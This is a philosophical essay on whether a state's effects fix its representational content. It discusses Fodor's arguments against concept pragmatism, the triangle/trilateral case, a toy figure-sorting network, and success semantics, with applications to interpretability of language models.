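# Can Output-Side Roles Fix the Content of a Neural Network's Internal Representations?

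## What does it mean for a state's effects to fix its content?

In the philosophy of mind, the *content* of an internal state is what the state is about, or what has to be so for it to be true. When John judges that the sun is bright, for example, something in his brain is about the sun, and not about the moon or his retina. A theory of content tries to explain what gives a state one content rather than another. Scientists also attribute content to internal states. A neuroscientist may describe a cell in the visual cortex as standing for an edge, and a computer scientist may describe a pattern of numbers in an artificial neural network as standing for Paris.

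An internal state's *input-side role* consists of what causes it or correlates with it. Its *output-side role* consists of what it causes, both in later processing and in the system's final behavior. Some theories derive content from the input-side role, some from the output-side role, and many from both. Philosophers disputed whether output-side roles help fix content for much of the twentieth century. The dispute now matters in practice because researchers who study the internals of language models alter a state, observe how the output changes, and infer from the change what the state represented.

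### Content, vehicle and error

John's belief that the sun is bright has the same content as his hope that it is, as the English sentence "The sun is bright", and as its French translation (Ryder 2009, *Problems of representation II*). The English and French sentences differ in their *vehicle*, the physical item that carries the content. In a neural network, the vehicle is usually a pattern of *activations*, the numbers that the network's units take on while it processes a particular input. One can describe a vehicle completely without saying what it represents.

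A representation's vehicle and its content are easy to confuse. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) relays a warning that machine-learning researchers use "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. If increasing a network's activation along a certain direction yields text about cats, that is a fact about a vehicle. Concluding that the direction represents cats requires a further step.

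A state with content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with measles. Colleen's spots mean measles in the sense that smoke means fire, so if she doesn't have measles, they never meant measles. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she doesn't have measles and the sentence is false. Thoughts are like the sentence, so a theory of their content has to allow for *misrepresentation*, where a state has content but is inaccurate.

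*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and who then reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual system seems to misrepresent where things are. Yet flipping an image destroys no information, so the wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. A theory that considers only how much information a state carries therefore cannot account for the mistake.

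*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an imaginary network that behaves almost like a simple circuit for telling whether two items are the same. When the network departs from the circuit and outputs the wrong label, it is natural to say that some part of the network has misrepresented two different items as the same, and perhaps that this misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label.

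### The naturalistic condition

An alcohol thermometer standing at 10°C represents the air temperature, and the easiest explanation is that people read it that way. This kind of explanation works well enough for thermometers and percent signs, but not for the thoughts of the people who read them. If John's thought about the sun needed an interpreter to give it content, the interpreter's thought would need another interpreter, and, as Ryder points out, an infinite regress threatens. A researcher's label for a hidden unit, like a percent sign, has content because people interpret it. It is harder to say what content, if any, the unit has before anyone labels it.

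Most participants in the debate therefore look for a *naturalistic condition*, which is a condition for having a content that can be stated without using meaning, belief or any other notion of content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted sufficient conditions, "in non-semantic and non-intentional terms", for one bit of the world to be about another (Boghossian, *Naturalizing Content*). "Intentional" here means being about something. Fodor wanted such conditions because he expected the physicists' final list of basic properties to include spin and charge but not aboutness. He concluded, in a line quoted in Segal's *Keep Making Sense*, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Boghossian thinks this is too quick, since he sees no obvious reason why a real property must be identical with, or depend on, something on the physicists' list.

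Some respectable theories fail the condition. The philosopher Paul Grice held, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This may be a good account of utterances, but it relies on intentions, which already have contents. Among claims about networks, "This unit's activity raises the probability that the network outputs 'cat'" meets the condition, but "The network uses this unit to think about cats" fails it because a thought about cats already has content.

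### Information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two kinds of principle in most theories of content. *Information principles* tie what a state represents to what causes it or correlates with it, possibly under special conditions such as those of evolution or training. If a unit in a network typically fires when the input shows a cat, then by such a principle the unit represents cats. *Use principles* tie content to the state's effects. Roughly, a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. If a researcher amplifies the unit and the system then talks about cats or looks for them, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats.

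If "directed at" means that the system wants a cat, or takes a cat to be present, then the use principle presupposes the kind of content it is meant to explain. A naturalistic version has to describe the behaviour without assuming content, and much of the difficulty of use theories lies in finding such a description that still picks out a single content.

Yetman quantifies information as *mutual information*, defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). H(X) is the *entropy* of X, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once the value of Y is known. If smoke and fire were independent, learning about one would not reduce the surprise about the other, and their mutual information would be zero. Mutual information is symmetrical, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation is not symmetrical,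 since a thought about Paris represents Paris but Paris does not represent the thought.

Yetman therefore adds conditions about use. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the represented feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman intends these conditions, together with the information condition, to suffice for representation, but stays neutral on whether language models represent only text or also the world that the text describes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar list from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: activations represent a feature of the input if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and misrepresentation is possible. Chalmers thinks a theory of content must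 allow for misrepresentation, but doubts that this possibility helps determine what the content is.

States often carry information that isn't used. For example, the signals that leave the retina carry information about which object is in view, but Baker and colleagues observe that its format requires much more processing before the rest of the brain can act on it. According to Chalmers, many believe that neither information-based nor use-based principles will yield a complete theory by themselves. Information-based principles suit perception but do less well with concepts like *addition* or *democracy*, while use-based principles handle abstract concepts better but often don't narrow the possible contents to one.

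Theories that fix a state's content by its causes rather than its effects face a difficulty that Fodor named the *disjunction problem*. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. If a fox seen far off in bad light causes the state that dogs usually cause, the viewer has intuitively mistaken a fox for a dog. But foxes in bad light are among the causes of the state, so the theory implies that it represents *dog or fox*. Since a fox is a dog or a fox, the viewer has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to any error, so the theory leaves no room for misrepresentation. It also assigns the wrong content in cases where nobody makes a mistake. A thought about platypuses can cause a thought about cows, and then, as Boghossian notes, the theory implies that "cow" means *cow or platypus-thought*.

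An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, but which conditions are good depends on what the state is about. In Ryder's examples, recognising a tuba may take good light, while recognising a star takes darkness. A theorist who uses the content to choose the conditions has broken the naturalistic requirement. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the problem for machine learning. Large models that differ in architecture and training data seem to organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways, but they argue that this similarity cannot establish which of many correlated things a state represents. They recommend looking downstream, at the parts of a system that use the state. Fodor's own solution still relied on causes, but ranked them by which depend on which.

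### What "fixing" content can mean

The claim that a state's effects fix its content can mean that the effects are evidence of the content or that they constitute it. Spots are evidence of measles, for example, but having measles doesn't consist in having spots. Chalmers makes both kinds of claim. He holds as a principle that what a state represents *depends* on how the system uses it. He also remarks, as a point about method, that if amplifying a unit makes the system talk about cats, this is *some evidence* that the unit represents cats. A researcher could accept the remark about method and still reject the principle. She might hold that the unit represents cats because pictures of cats activated it during training, and treat amplifying it as a convenient way to find out what it represents.

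The constitutive claim is much riskier than the evidential one. If output-side role alone constitutes content, then any two states with the same output-side role have the same content, so a single pair with the same effects but different contents refutes the claim. The evidential claim can survive such exceptions, just as spots remain a useful sign of one illness even though others also cause them. A more modest constitutive view holds that effects fix content only in part and that causes or history fix the rest. Such a pair need not count against that view.

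Helping to cause a content is also different from constituting it. People's concept DOG responds to dogs because they know how dogs look and that they bark. Fodor agreed, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains that he thought such knowledge only helps cause the concept to have its content and does not constitute that content. What mattered to him was that the mind responds to dogs, and he treated how it does so as an engineering question.

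People also confuse a content with the attitude someone takes to it. The belief that a war has broken out and the desire that one break out share a content, but it matters a great deal which of them an AI system has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* reports that philosophers often separate belief-like from desire-like attitudes by *direction of fit*. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

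There is a strong case that a state's effects settle which attitude it is, such as a belief or a desire, and Fodor's theory allows for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this theory, a person believes that p if and only if they stand in a certain psychological relation to a mental representation S that means that p. Defenders of the theory typically analyse this relation by its *functional role*, in which S serves as a basis for inference, combines with desires to produce actions, and so on. They say for short that S is in the person's "belief box". If the same S is in the "desire box", the person has a desire with the same content.

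None of this addresses the clause that S means that p. Someone can know which box a sentence is in without knowing what it means. So Fodor could be a *functionalist* about mental states, defining them by their causal roles, and still deny that functional role fixes content. In the 1960s and early 1970s he had accepted a form of *conceptual role semantics*, on which a representation's content depends partly on its connections with other representations, but he later argued against every version of that view. On his later view, proving that some state of a language model plays the role of a belief would not settle what the belief's content is.

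The word "effects" can also be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it covers only final behaviour. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. David Lewis, replying to Davidson, allowed his interpreter all the physical facts about the person, including those inside the head. On the broad reading, a state's effects include everything that happens downstream of it. Baker and colleagues count a state as used even when it affects behaviour only later, through memory. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input but compute it quite differently, and a difference in use can distinguish their internal states only on the broad reading. An argument that behaviour underdetermines content therefore has to be extended before it counts against a theory of internal use.

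### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list, called the *residual stream*, passes through the model's *layers* in sequence. Each layer computes something from the list, partly using information from earlier token positions, and adds the result back to it. According to Chalmers, the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, has somewhat over 10,000 numbers per token.

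The model uses the last state of the stream to compute a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into *next-token probabilities*: the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against any other by about 2.7. The program usually draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A state in an early layer can therefore affect later layers, later positions and the logits. Through the token drawn, it can also affect everything the model processes afterwards.

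Arguments about what such states represent often use two research tools, probes and steering. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations, such as whether the input is a picture of a cat. A successful probe shows that the activations carry this information, but not whether the network uses it. *Steering* means changing activations during a run to change what the model does, so it bears directly on their output-side role.

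### A network that sorts figures

The problem arises even in a far smaller network. Its input is a drawing of one closed figure with straight sides, and its output is "yes" or "no". After training, it outputs "yes" for three-sided figures and "no" for all others. A hidden unit, H, is active for exactly the three-sided figures. H alone determines the output, which is "yes" when H is active and "no" when it is not.

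A probe on H would score perfectly. Steering would also work, since switching H on when the input is a square produces "yes", and switching it off when the input is a triangle produces "no". So H carries information that the network uses, but what does H represent?

The content of a state H might be *triangle*, a figure with three angles, or *trilateral*, a figure with three sides. These contents differ, because a child who counts corners but has never thought to count sides can think of a figure as a triangle without thinking of it as a trilateral. But a closed figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, so the two terms are *coextensive*, true of exactly the same things, and no drawing could show one without the other. Mutual information can't distinguish them either, because "is a triangle" and "is a trilateral" take the same value for every input, so H carries the same information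 about both. The pair comes from *Having Concepts* (Fodor, 2004), which uses it to argue that sorting reveals a concept only to someone who already knows which concept guides the sorting.

Or H might mean *say yes*, which would make it an instruction to the output stage, with the direction of fit of a desire. If H then activated for a square, it would be a bad instruction, not a false report. In a richer system, one might check whether H functions as a belief or a desire, but this network is too simple to have either.

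A defender of use will answer that H has too little downstream of it. In one version of the network, we could add a part that marks each corner of the drawing whenever H is active, and in a second version, a part that measures each side instead. H would then have a different output-side role in each version, and *say yes* seems to leave out too much to be its content in either. It remains open whether H would mean *triangle* in the first and *trilateral* in the second, or whether the two versions would merely use H differently, with its content still unsettled.

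## Why did Fodor hold that behaviour cannot identify a concept?

After H becomes active, one version of the toy network marks corners and the other measures sides. Fodor had to deny that this difference could make H mean *triangle* in one and *trilateral* in the other. In *Having Concepts*, which began as a 2002 lecture, he argued that what a thinker can do with a concept is no part of what makes it that concept, and that nearly every important philosopher of mind in the twentieth century had assumed the opposite.

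Fodor was arguing against *concept pragmatism*, his name for the view that having a concept consists in having certain abilities. He reduced these abilities to two, *sorting* and *inferring*. A person who has the concept TREE (philosophers often write concept names in capitals) can sort trees from other things, at least in good conditions. That person will also accept the inference that an old woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. Pragmatists claim that having TREE consists, at least partly, in being able to do these things, which is a stronger claim than that people who have TREE can usually do them.

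Fodor preferred a view he called Cartesian, on which having the concept DOG is simply being able to think about dogs as such. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, thinking of them only as Granny's favourite animals isn't enough to have the concept. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, quotes Fodor giving the same account of TABLE and PRIME NUMBER.

Having a concept is a separate topic from the concept's content, but pragmatists connect the two. Verdejo (2013), in *The Rationalist Reply to Fodor's Analyticity and Circularity Challenge*, describes the connection as two commitments. The first is that an inferential role specifies the content that makes a concept C the concept it is, and the second is that a thinker has C when something plays that role in the thinker's cognitive life. Fodor mostly attacked the second claim, so his arguments threaten the first only for theorists who hold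 both, as most pragmatists do.

### Sorting dogs and sorting barkers

Imagine that all dogs bark and nothing else does. A woman at an animal shelter has the concept BARKER but not DOG. When she separates the barkers from the other animals, she puts all the dogs in one group and all the other animals in another. Someone sorting by DOG would produce the same two groups, so the groups don't show which concept she used.

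Some concepts can be told apart by counting what a person would do as well as what she does. Someone who sorts animals by whether they bark would put a mute dog with the cats and a barking fox with the dogs, while someone sorting by DOG would do neither. Fodor accepted that such cases matter, but pointed out that they can't separate TRIANGLE from CLOSED TRILATERAL, or TWO from THE ONLY EVEN PRIME. A complete record of how someone would sort every possible figure would fit TRIANGLE and CLOSED TRILATERAL equally well, yet a child who counts only corners has just the first. Likewise, many children have TWO long before they have PRIME, which they need in order to have THE ONLY EVEN PRIME.

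Something must distinguish a child who sorts figures as triangles from a child who sorts them as trilaterals. The natural suggestion is that they sort according to different concepts. But nobody can sort according to TRIANGLE without having TRIANGLE, and having TRIANGLE was what the ability to sort was supposed to explain. The whole argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. If an ability to sort makes it the case that someone has C rather than another concept, that ability must differ from the abilities that go with other concepts.
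2. Concepts that are true of the same things lead to the same actual sorting.
3. Concepts that are necessarily true of the same things lead to the same sorting in every possible case.
4. Some concepts that are necessarily true of the same things are nevertheless distinct, because a thinker can have one and lack the other.
5. So only sorting *according to C* guarantees that someone has C.
6. Nobody can sort according to C without having C.
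7. So an account of having C in terms of sorting presupposes what it is meant to explain.

Fodor found the same problem in Wittgenstein. As Fodor read him, Wittgenstein held that the criteria for applying a concept help constitute its content. The criteria for applying PAIN to other people are behavioural, such as groaning. But a person who sorts people by whether they groan may have only the concept of groaning. If she takes the groans to be symptoms of pain, she already has the concept PAIN.

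Fodor suggested in a footnote that having a criterion in mind requires a representation of the criterion that plays "the right kind" of causal role in the sorting. He therefore agreed that a representation's effects help explain why people sort as they do. But he objected that the representation of the criterion must have a content before anyone can explain the sorting in this way.

Erenfryd (2021), in *Pragmatismo de conceptos y circularidad*, rejects the first step. A pragmatist can hold that sorting is necessary for having a concept without holding that it is sufficient to identify the concept. Two concepts may apply to the same things but differ in what follows from applying them, and a thinker who has either concept must also grasp its consequences. For example, someone who classifies a drawing as a triangle will be ready to draw conclusions about its angles. This is a good reply to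 the argument about sorting, but it relies on inference to tell such concepts apart, and Fodor had separate arguments about inference.

Sorting connects inputs with outputs, so the argument concerns both. The simplest causal theory can't distinguish *triangle* from *trilateral* either, because every triangle that causes a state is also a trilateral. If the seven steps refute theories that ground content in effects, they also threaten theories that ground it in causes, including Fodor's.

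### Describing effects with and without content

The argument about sorting suggests a dilemma for any theory that derives content from effects, though Fodor did not put it in this two-sided form himself. If a theorist describes a state's effects without mentioning content, as movements, sounds, printed tokens or changes in activation, the effects seem too coarse, since the same ones fit several contents. If the theorist instead describes them in terms of content, saying for instance that the person sorted the figures *as triangles*, the description is fine-grained enough but no longer gives a naturalistic condition.

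Fodor came closest to stating this dilemma when he divided the behaviourists into crude ones, such as Quine and Skinner, and sophisticated ones, such as Ryle, Wittgenstein and Davidson. The crude behaviourists thought a purely behavioural vocabulary could specify the know-how that makes up a concept, and the sophisticated ones thought it couldn't. Fodor rejected both views, wishing "a plague on both their houses".

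Castellano (2018), in *Concepts*, compares a machine and a human expert that both remove rotten fruit from a conveyor belt and behave identically in all the same circumstances. The machine has a disposition to pick out the items that are in fact rotten. On Castellano's account, the expert picks them out *because* they fall under the concept, and can therefore do it correctly or incorrectly by the concept's standard. Describing what the expert has and the machine lacks requires mentioning the concept. Castellano concludes that cognitive abilities presuppose concepts, but he attributes the circularity to the nature of abilities, whereas Fodor attributed it to what it takes to have a concept.

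An account can avoid circularity and still fail to be naturalistic. Suppose someone explains having the concept TRIANGLE as using the concept ANGLE to sort figures by how many angles they have. This isn't circular, because ANGLE is a different concept, but it still relies on a state with content, which a naturalist also has to explain. Davidson, however, never promised to say in physical terms what makes a thought about triangles. A description that uses content is a failure only for those who want a naturalistic condition, including anyone who hopes to work out the contents of a network's representations from a complete account of its wiring.

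An older objection to behaviourism, which Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each made in 1957, is that no single belief determines behaviour by itself. A man who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, believes that the umbrella works, and has no stronger wish to keep his hands free. If he wants to get wet, he will leave it at home. So a behaviourist cannot define the man's belief without mentioning his desires, or his desires without mentioning his beliefs.

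This difficulty is more serious than the one about triangles. TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL are at least true of the same things, but here the same action fits opposite beliefs about the weather. A man who goes out without his umbrella may believe that it is dry and want to stay dry, or believe that it is pouring and want to get wet. Other actions will help to decide between these beliefs, but each can again be explained by more than one combination of beliefs and desires.

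Functionalists avoid the circularity by defining all the attitudes together. They say that there are some states that relate in such-and-such ways to inputs, to behaviour and to one another. Each definition mentions the other states only by their places in this causal pattern, so no state has to be defined before the others. But more than one assignment of contents may fit the pattern, and interpretationists usually add a principle of charity to choose between assignments.

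### What it takes to have AND

Inference might identify a concept even where sorting cannot. The most promising case is AND, because the word "and" doesn't seem to refer to anything, so its meaning might consist entirely of the rules for using it. These rules include inferring p from "p and q", inferring q from "p and q", and inferring "p and q" from p and q taken separately. Christopher Peacocke proposed in *A Study of Concepts* (1992) that to have the concept of conjunction is to find inferences of these forms "primitively compelling", and to find them so because they have these forms.

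Atomists hold that most concepts get their contents independently of their connections with other concepts. *Atomism, pluralism and conceptual content* (2020) observes that they generally make an exception for logical concepts, for which they favour inferential roles.

Fodor granted that the rules may specify what "and" means, but he denied that having the concept consists in following them. Peacocke's condition requires a thinker to accept certain inferences because of their form, and Fodor objected that "because" can be read in two ways. If it means only that the form *causes* her to accept the inference, then someone could meet the condition by reflex, or through a rare disease that makes people accept conjunctions exactly when they accept both parts. If it means that the form is her *reason* for accepting the inference, then she accepts "p and q" because she believes that p and q are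 both true, and she needs the concept of conjunction to have that reason.

Fodor did not think the notion of form could help either. The logical form of "John swims and Mary swims" includes the conjunction, so recognising it means using the concept of conjunction. The syntactic form is only an arrangement of symbols, and the inference is valid because of what the symbols mean.

Rey (2004), in *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?*, replies that functional and computational definitions easily avoid this circle, and that Fodor himself had pioneered them decades earlier. For example, a program can contain a symbol governed by two rules. Whenever a stored formula joins two others with the symbol, the program may store either of them separately, and whenever it has stored two formulas, it may join them with the symbol. A description of the program needn't mention conjunction, and the program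 needn't consult a representation of the rules, because it is built to follow them.

Fodor could object that such a program has only an elaborate case of conjunctivitis. But he had long held that thinking is computation, in which a system moves from symbol to symbol because of their form. If so, some transitions caused by form must count as reasoning. A thinker can't have a further reason for every step, so at some point an explanation has to mention causes that aren't reasons. For AND, Rey seems to have the stronger argument.

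Erenfryd answers the charge of circularity by describing how someone acquires a concept. A learner with no concepts makes sounds, other people correct her, and her transitions from sound to sound gradually come to match those of competent speakers. She then acquires the concepts together with the ability to infer with them. The circle arises only if she has to represent the rule or the premises before she can learn to follow the rule. This answers the charge. But Erenfryd explains the concepts by norms of correct use, and the learner's teachers already have concepts, so a naturalist would want to know what makes a use correct or incorrect.

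An account that works for AND might not extend to many other concepts. Fodor noted that logical words are special, and that what suits "and" may not suit "tree", which purports to refer to something.

### All of a concept's roles, or only some?

If inferences help constitute a concept's content, we have to say which ones do. Fodor saw only two answers and thought neither worked: *holism*, on which every inference involving the concept counts, and *molecularism*, on which only some do.

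Holism makes it almost impossible for two people to share a concept. Nearly everyone has some eccentric belief about dogs, and each such belief adds inferences that other people wouldn't draw. One person's DOG would then differ from another's, and her own would change whenever her beliefs about dogs did. Nobody could agree or disagree with anyone else about dogs, or remember what they used to believe about them. Some holists answer that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. Fodor rejected this reply, citing his work with Ernest Lepore.

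The same consequences would follow for a language model. A pattern of activations that occurs when the text mentions Paris affects many numbers in later layers, and a little further training changes most of those effects slightly. If the pattern's content consisted of all its effects, hardly any content would survive an update, and two models with different weights would share almost no contents.

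Molecularism avoids this, but it needs a principle for choosing which inferences determine a concept's content. Fodor thought any such principle would rely on the distinction between *analytic* truths, which are true in virtue of meaning, and *synthetic* truths, which also depend on how the world is. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is supposed to be analytic, while the one from "bachelor" to "untidy" isn't.

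W. V. Quine had argued that nobody can tell which truths are analytic. Fodor agreed, but thought this showed only a limit on what people can know. His own objection was that nobody could say what would *make* a truth analytic. He doubted the old answer that complex concepts contain simpler ones as parts, because he saw no reason to believe that UNMARRIED is part of BACHELOR. Another answer is that convention makes such sentences true, but "copper is a metal" is true at least partly because copper is a metal, whatever anyone stipulates.

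Verdejo argues that Fodor's challenge is to find a principled way of picking out the roles that constitute content, and that a theory must meet it whether or not it accepts analytic truths. He gives the example of Peacocke, who rejects truth in virtue of meaning but still holds that some roles are constitutive. Verdejo's own theory uses rationality to pick out those roles. That may answer Fodor's challenge, but it is less useful to a naturalist, because whether a step is rational ordinarily depends on the contents of the states it connects.

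Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, offers an approach that is friendlier to naturalism. He treats the analytic/synthetic distinction as a posit of explanatory psychology, to be defended by what it helps explain, and he individuates concepts by the judgements people make rather than by what they know. He quotes Fodor's reply to his commentators, where Fodor said that one may have to choose between a theory of concepts that serves epistemology and one that helps explain how the mind works. Like Fodor, Rives chooses the second, but he still arrives at a kind of concept pragmatism. On this approach, experiments could provide evidence about which roles constitute a concept. But a role may be important in explaining behaviour without constituting any content, so the approach still needs an argument that connects explanatory importance to content.

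Fodor's remaining argument concerns *compositionality*, the principle that the content of a complex thought depends on the contents of its parts and how they are put together. This principle explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. He argued that abilities to sort things don't combine in this way. Nobody can recognise every dog in all conditions, so a reasonable pragmatist will require only that a person recognise good examples in favourable conditions. But the good examples and favourable conditions for a complex concept can't be worked out from those for its parts.

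Fodor gave the example of a night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, and night-fliers at night, but the best way to recognise a night-flying bluebird might be by a song that only it sings after dark. A person could therefore be good at recognising blue things, birds and night-fliers but bad at recognising night-flying bluebirds, even though she can think about them.

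A pragmatist can answer that only simple concepts require an ability to sort. These abilities help determine what BLUE, BIRD and NIGHT-FLYING apply to, and the rules of combination then determine what a complex concept built from them applies to, whether or not the thinker could spot an example. The argument therefore works mainly against pragmatists who require a separate ability for every complex concept.

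### Counting corners and counting sides

The toy network is a convenient test of the main argument. Even a table of the original network's responses to every possible closed, straight-sided figure wouldn't favour *triangle* over *trilateral*.

A researcher might test the network on kinds of drawings that weren't in its training data. An open zigzag of four strokes has four sides but only three corners, while one of three strokes has three sides and two corners. If the network outputs "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, that is good evidence that it relies on corners. But it doesn't show that H means *triangle*, because a zigzag isn't a triangle. Either H has some broader content, such as *thing with three corners*, or it has misrepresented the zigzag. The researcher can't tell which without already knowing what H represents.

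She can also look inside the networks. One might have units that respond to corners and a stage that adds up their activity, while another does the same with edges. In both, H becomes active when the total reaches three. The networks give the same answers for every closed figure but compute them differently, and a description of their wiring can show how without mentioning content.

The best reply to the dilemma is that Fodor's examples show only that a system's outward sorting is too coarse to distinguish concepts that necessarily apply to the same things. They leave open whether some other description of the system that doesn't mention content is fine enough, and roles inside the system are plainly finer-grained than its behaviour.

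The reply needs care, though, if it is to support a theory based on output-side roles, because the counting takes place upstream of H. The counting belongs to the output-side role of the corner units but to the input-side role of H, and H has the same effects in both networks. H would have different effects only if the parts that mark corners or measure sides were added. This fits Erenfryd's proposal that what follows from applying a concept helps to distinguish it from others with the same extension.

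In these drawings, a corner is always a place where two sides meet, so saying that a unit responds to corners does more than report the wiring. The unit might represent *corner* or *meeting of two sides*, and the difficulty about H therefore also arises one level down. A defender can say that the whole pattern of connections settles the contents of all the units together, as functionalists say about belief and desire, but must then show that the pattern fits only one set of contents.

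Fodor would reply by asking which internal roles constitute H's content. Suppose H feeds a part that marks corners, and an engineer adds a connection, active on one drawing in a thousand, to a part that measures sides. H might still mean *triangle*, or it might now mean *trilateral*, or something that covers both. If every connection counts, any change to the wiring downstream of H changes its content, which is holism again. If only some connections count, the defender needs a principle for choosing them that doesn't mention what H represents.

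The rejoinder is serious, but it isn't a refutation. Fodor inferred that no principle exists from the fact that no one had found one, and he described his arguments as persuasive, not demonstrative. He also allowed that it may be vague whether a concept requires a given ability, and said there may be no fact about whether colour-blind people can have RED. If vagueness is tolerable there, a theory of internal roles needn't draw a sharp line between the connections that count and those that don't. It still has to give some reason why the corner-marking part matters more than the rare connection.

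Prinz and Clark (2004), in *Putting Concepts to Work*, think that Fodor gets the relation between thought and action backwards. His theory allows for a thinker who never acts, whereas the brains of evolved creatures exist to guide action. They conclude that the contents of thoughts depend, "in some non-unique but vitally important way", on what the thoughts enable creatures to do. Fodor could agree that brains exist to guide action and still deny that this fixes content. But a pair like TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL most directly threatens the extreme claim that effects alone determine content, and Prinz and Clark don't need that claim.

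### Fodor's own theory

Rey argues that Fodor's theory of content is open to the same objections Fodor raised against sorting. On that theory, leaving aside the ranking of causes that deals with error, the mental symbol DOG is about dogs because a law connects dogs with occurrences of DOG in the head. But if a law connects triangles with a mental symbol, trilaterals also cause that symbol in every possible case. A lawful connection therefore seems no better than an ability to sort at distinguishing the two concepts.

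Castellano has a related complaint. If his cat learned to hold up a sign reading "dog" whenever she met a dog, and only then, her behaviour would covary perfectly with dogs, but he sees no reason to conclude that she would represent them as dogs.

Fodor answers that two concepts can share a content but differ in form. Atomists like him individuate a concept by both its referent and its syntax, the formal properties of the mental symbol. This view addresses a puzzle that Rives takes from Gottlob Frege, in which a person is surprised to learn that the morning star is the evening star, although both concepts refer to Venus. For Fodor, she has two symbols for one planet. TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL could likewise be different symbols with the same content, which would explain how someone can have one without the other.

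This answer protects his theory but weakens his argument. If TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL have the same content, the fact that sorting can't distinguish them doesn't show that it fails to fix content. A pragmatist could say that sorting fixes what a concept refers to, and that the form of the symbol accounts for the remaining difference. If the two concepts do differ in content, neither sorting nor Fodor's laws can account for the difference. Either way, the example gives him no advantage over the pragmatist. His case against effects has to rest on the demand that the pragmatist say which inferential roles count. Fodor doesn't have to meet that demand himself, because his theory doesn't use inferential roles to fix content.

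Some critics doubt that Fodor's account avoids roles and abilities altogether. McGinn argues that it is a form of pragmatism, because it defines having a concept as the ability to think about something. Horsey (2006) starts from Fodor's theory but argues that it needs some rules of inference that help constitute content. Rey worries that, without roles or discriminations, the Cartesian view leaves meaning a first-person mystery, although he concedes that there are worse options than leaving meaning unanalysed for now and getting on with studying the mind.

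The appeal to form may make a state's effects relevant in another way. Two written letters with different shapes can count as the same letter because readers treat them alike. Something also has to determine when two patterns of activation in a network are the same symbol, since the exact numbers hardly ever recur. An obvious proposal is that they are the same symbol when later layers process them in the same way. A state's effects would then help determine which *vehicle* it is, even if Fodor was right that they do not help fix its content.

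## Can success or selection make effects fix content?

Fodor's challenge to anyone who derives content from effects is to pick out the effects that count without mentioning content. Two families of theory try to meet it. *Success semantics* counts the effects that get agents what they want. *Teleosemantics* counts the effects that explain why natural selection or learning preserved the mechanism that produces them. Both try to explain the difference between accurate and inaccurate states in terms of the difference between actions that go well and actions that go badly.

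### Beliefs as guides to success

In 1927 Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that refuses a certain kind of caterpillar after a bad experience with one. He suggested that its behaviour might count as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because refusing them is useful if and only if they are. J. T. Whyte developed this suggestion into a general theory of content in the early 1990s. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, defends a version of its central claim, which one can put, slightly tightened, as a formula:

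*A belief B has the truth condition p if and only if p is the least demanding condition that guarantees that, whenever B combines with a desire D to cause an action, the action satisfies D.*

Suppose a woman has a mental state B that makes her go to the fridge when she wants a pie and stay out of the kitchen when she wants to avoid it. Both actions get her what she wants if the pie is in the fridge, so B is the belief that the pie is in the fridge. If her son has moved the pie to the living room, she goes to the fridge for nothing, and B is false. B's content has to be the least demanding condition that guarantees success. Otherwise, B could equally mean that the pie is in the fridge and today is Tuesday, because that condition guarantees success too.

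Chisholm and Geach's objection to behaviourism does not undermine success theories, because a success theorist expects people with different desires to act differently on the same belief, and looks for the one condition under which all their actions succeed. False beliefs that sometimes lead to success are not a problem either. The woman may go to the fridge and meet her son there holding the pie, but one lucky success does not guarantee that actions of that type will succeed.

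Other objections are harder to meet. Nobody acts on one belief at a time. The woman also relies on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether it is locked, and if those are false, her errand can fail even though B is true. Adding "provided her other beliefs are true" would make the definition of truth circular. Papineau proposes to solve for all of a person's beliefs together, like simultaneous equations, so that the right truth conditions are the ones that jointly guarantee success. But her errand can fail even if all her beliefs are true, because it also depends on gravity and on the oxygen in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that she may have no beliefs about these.

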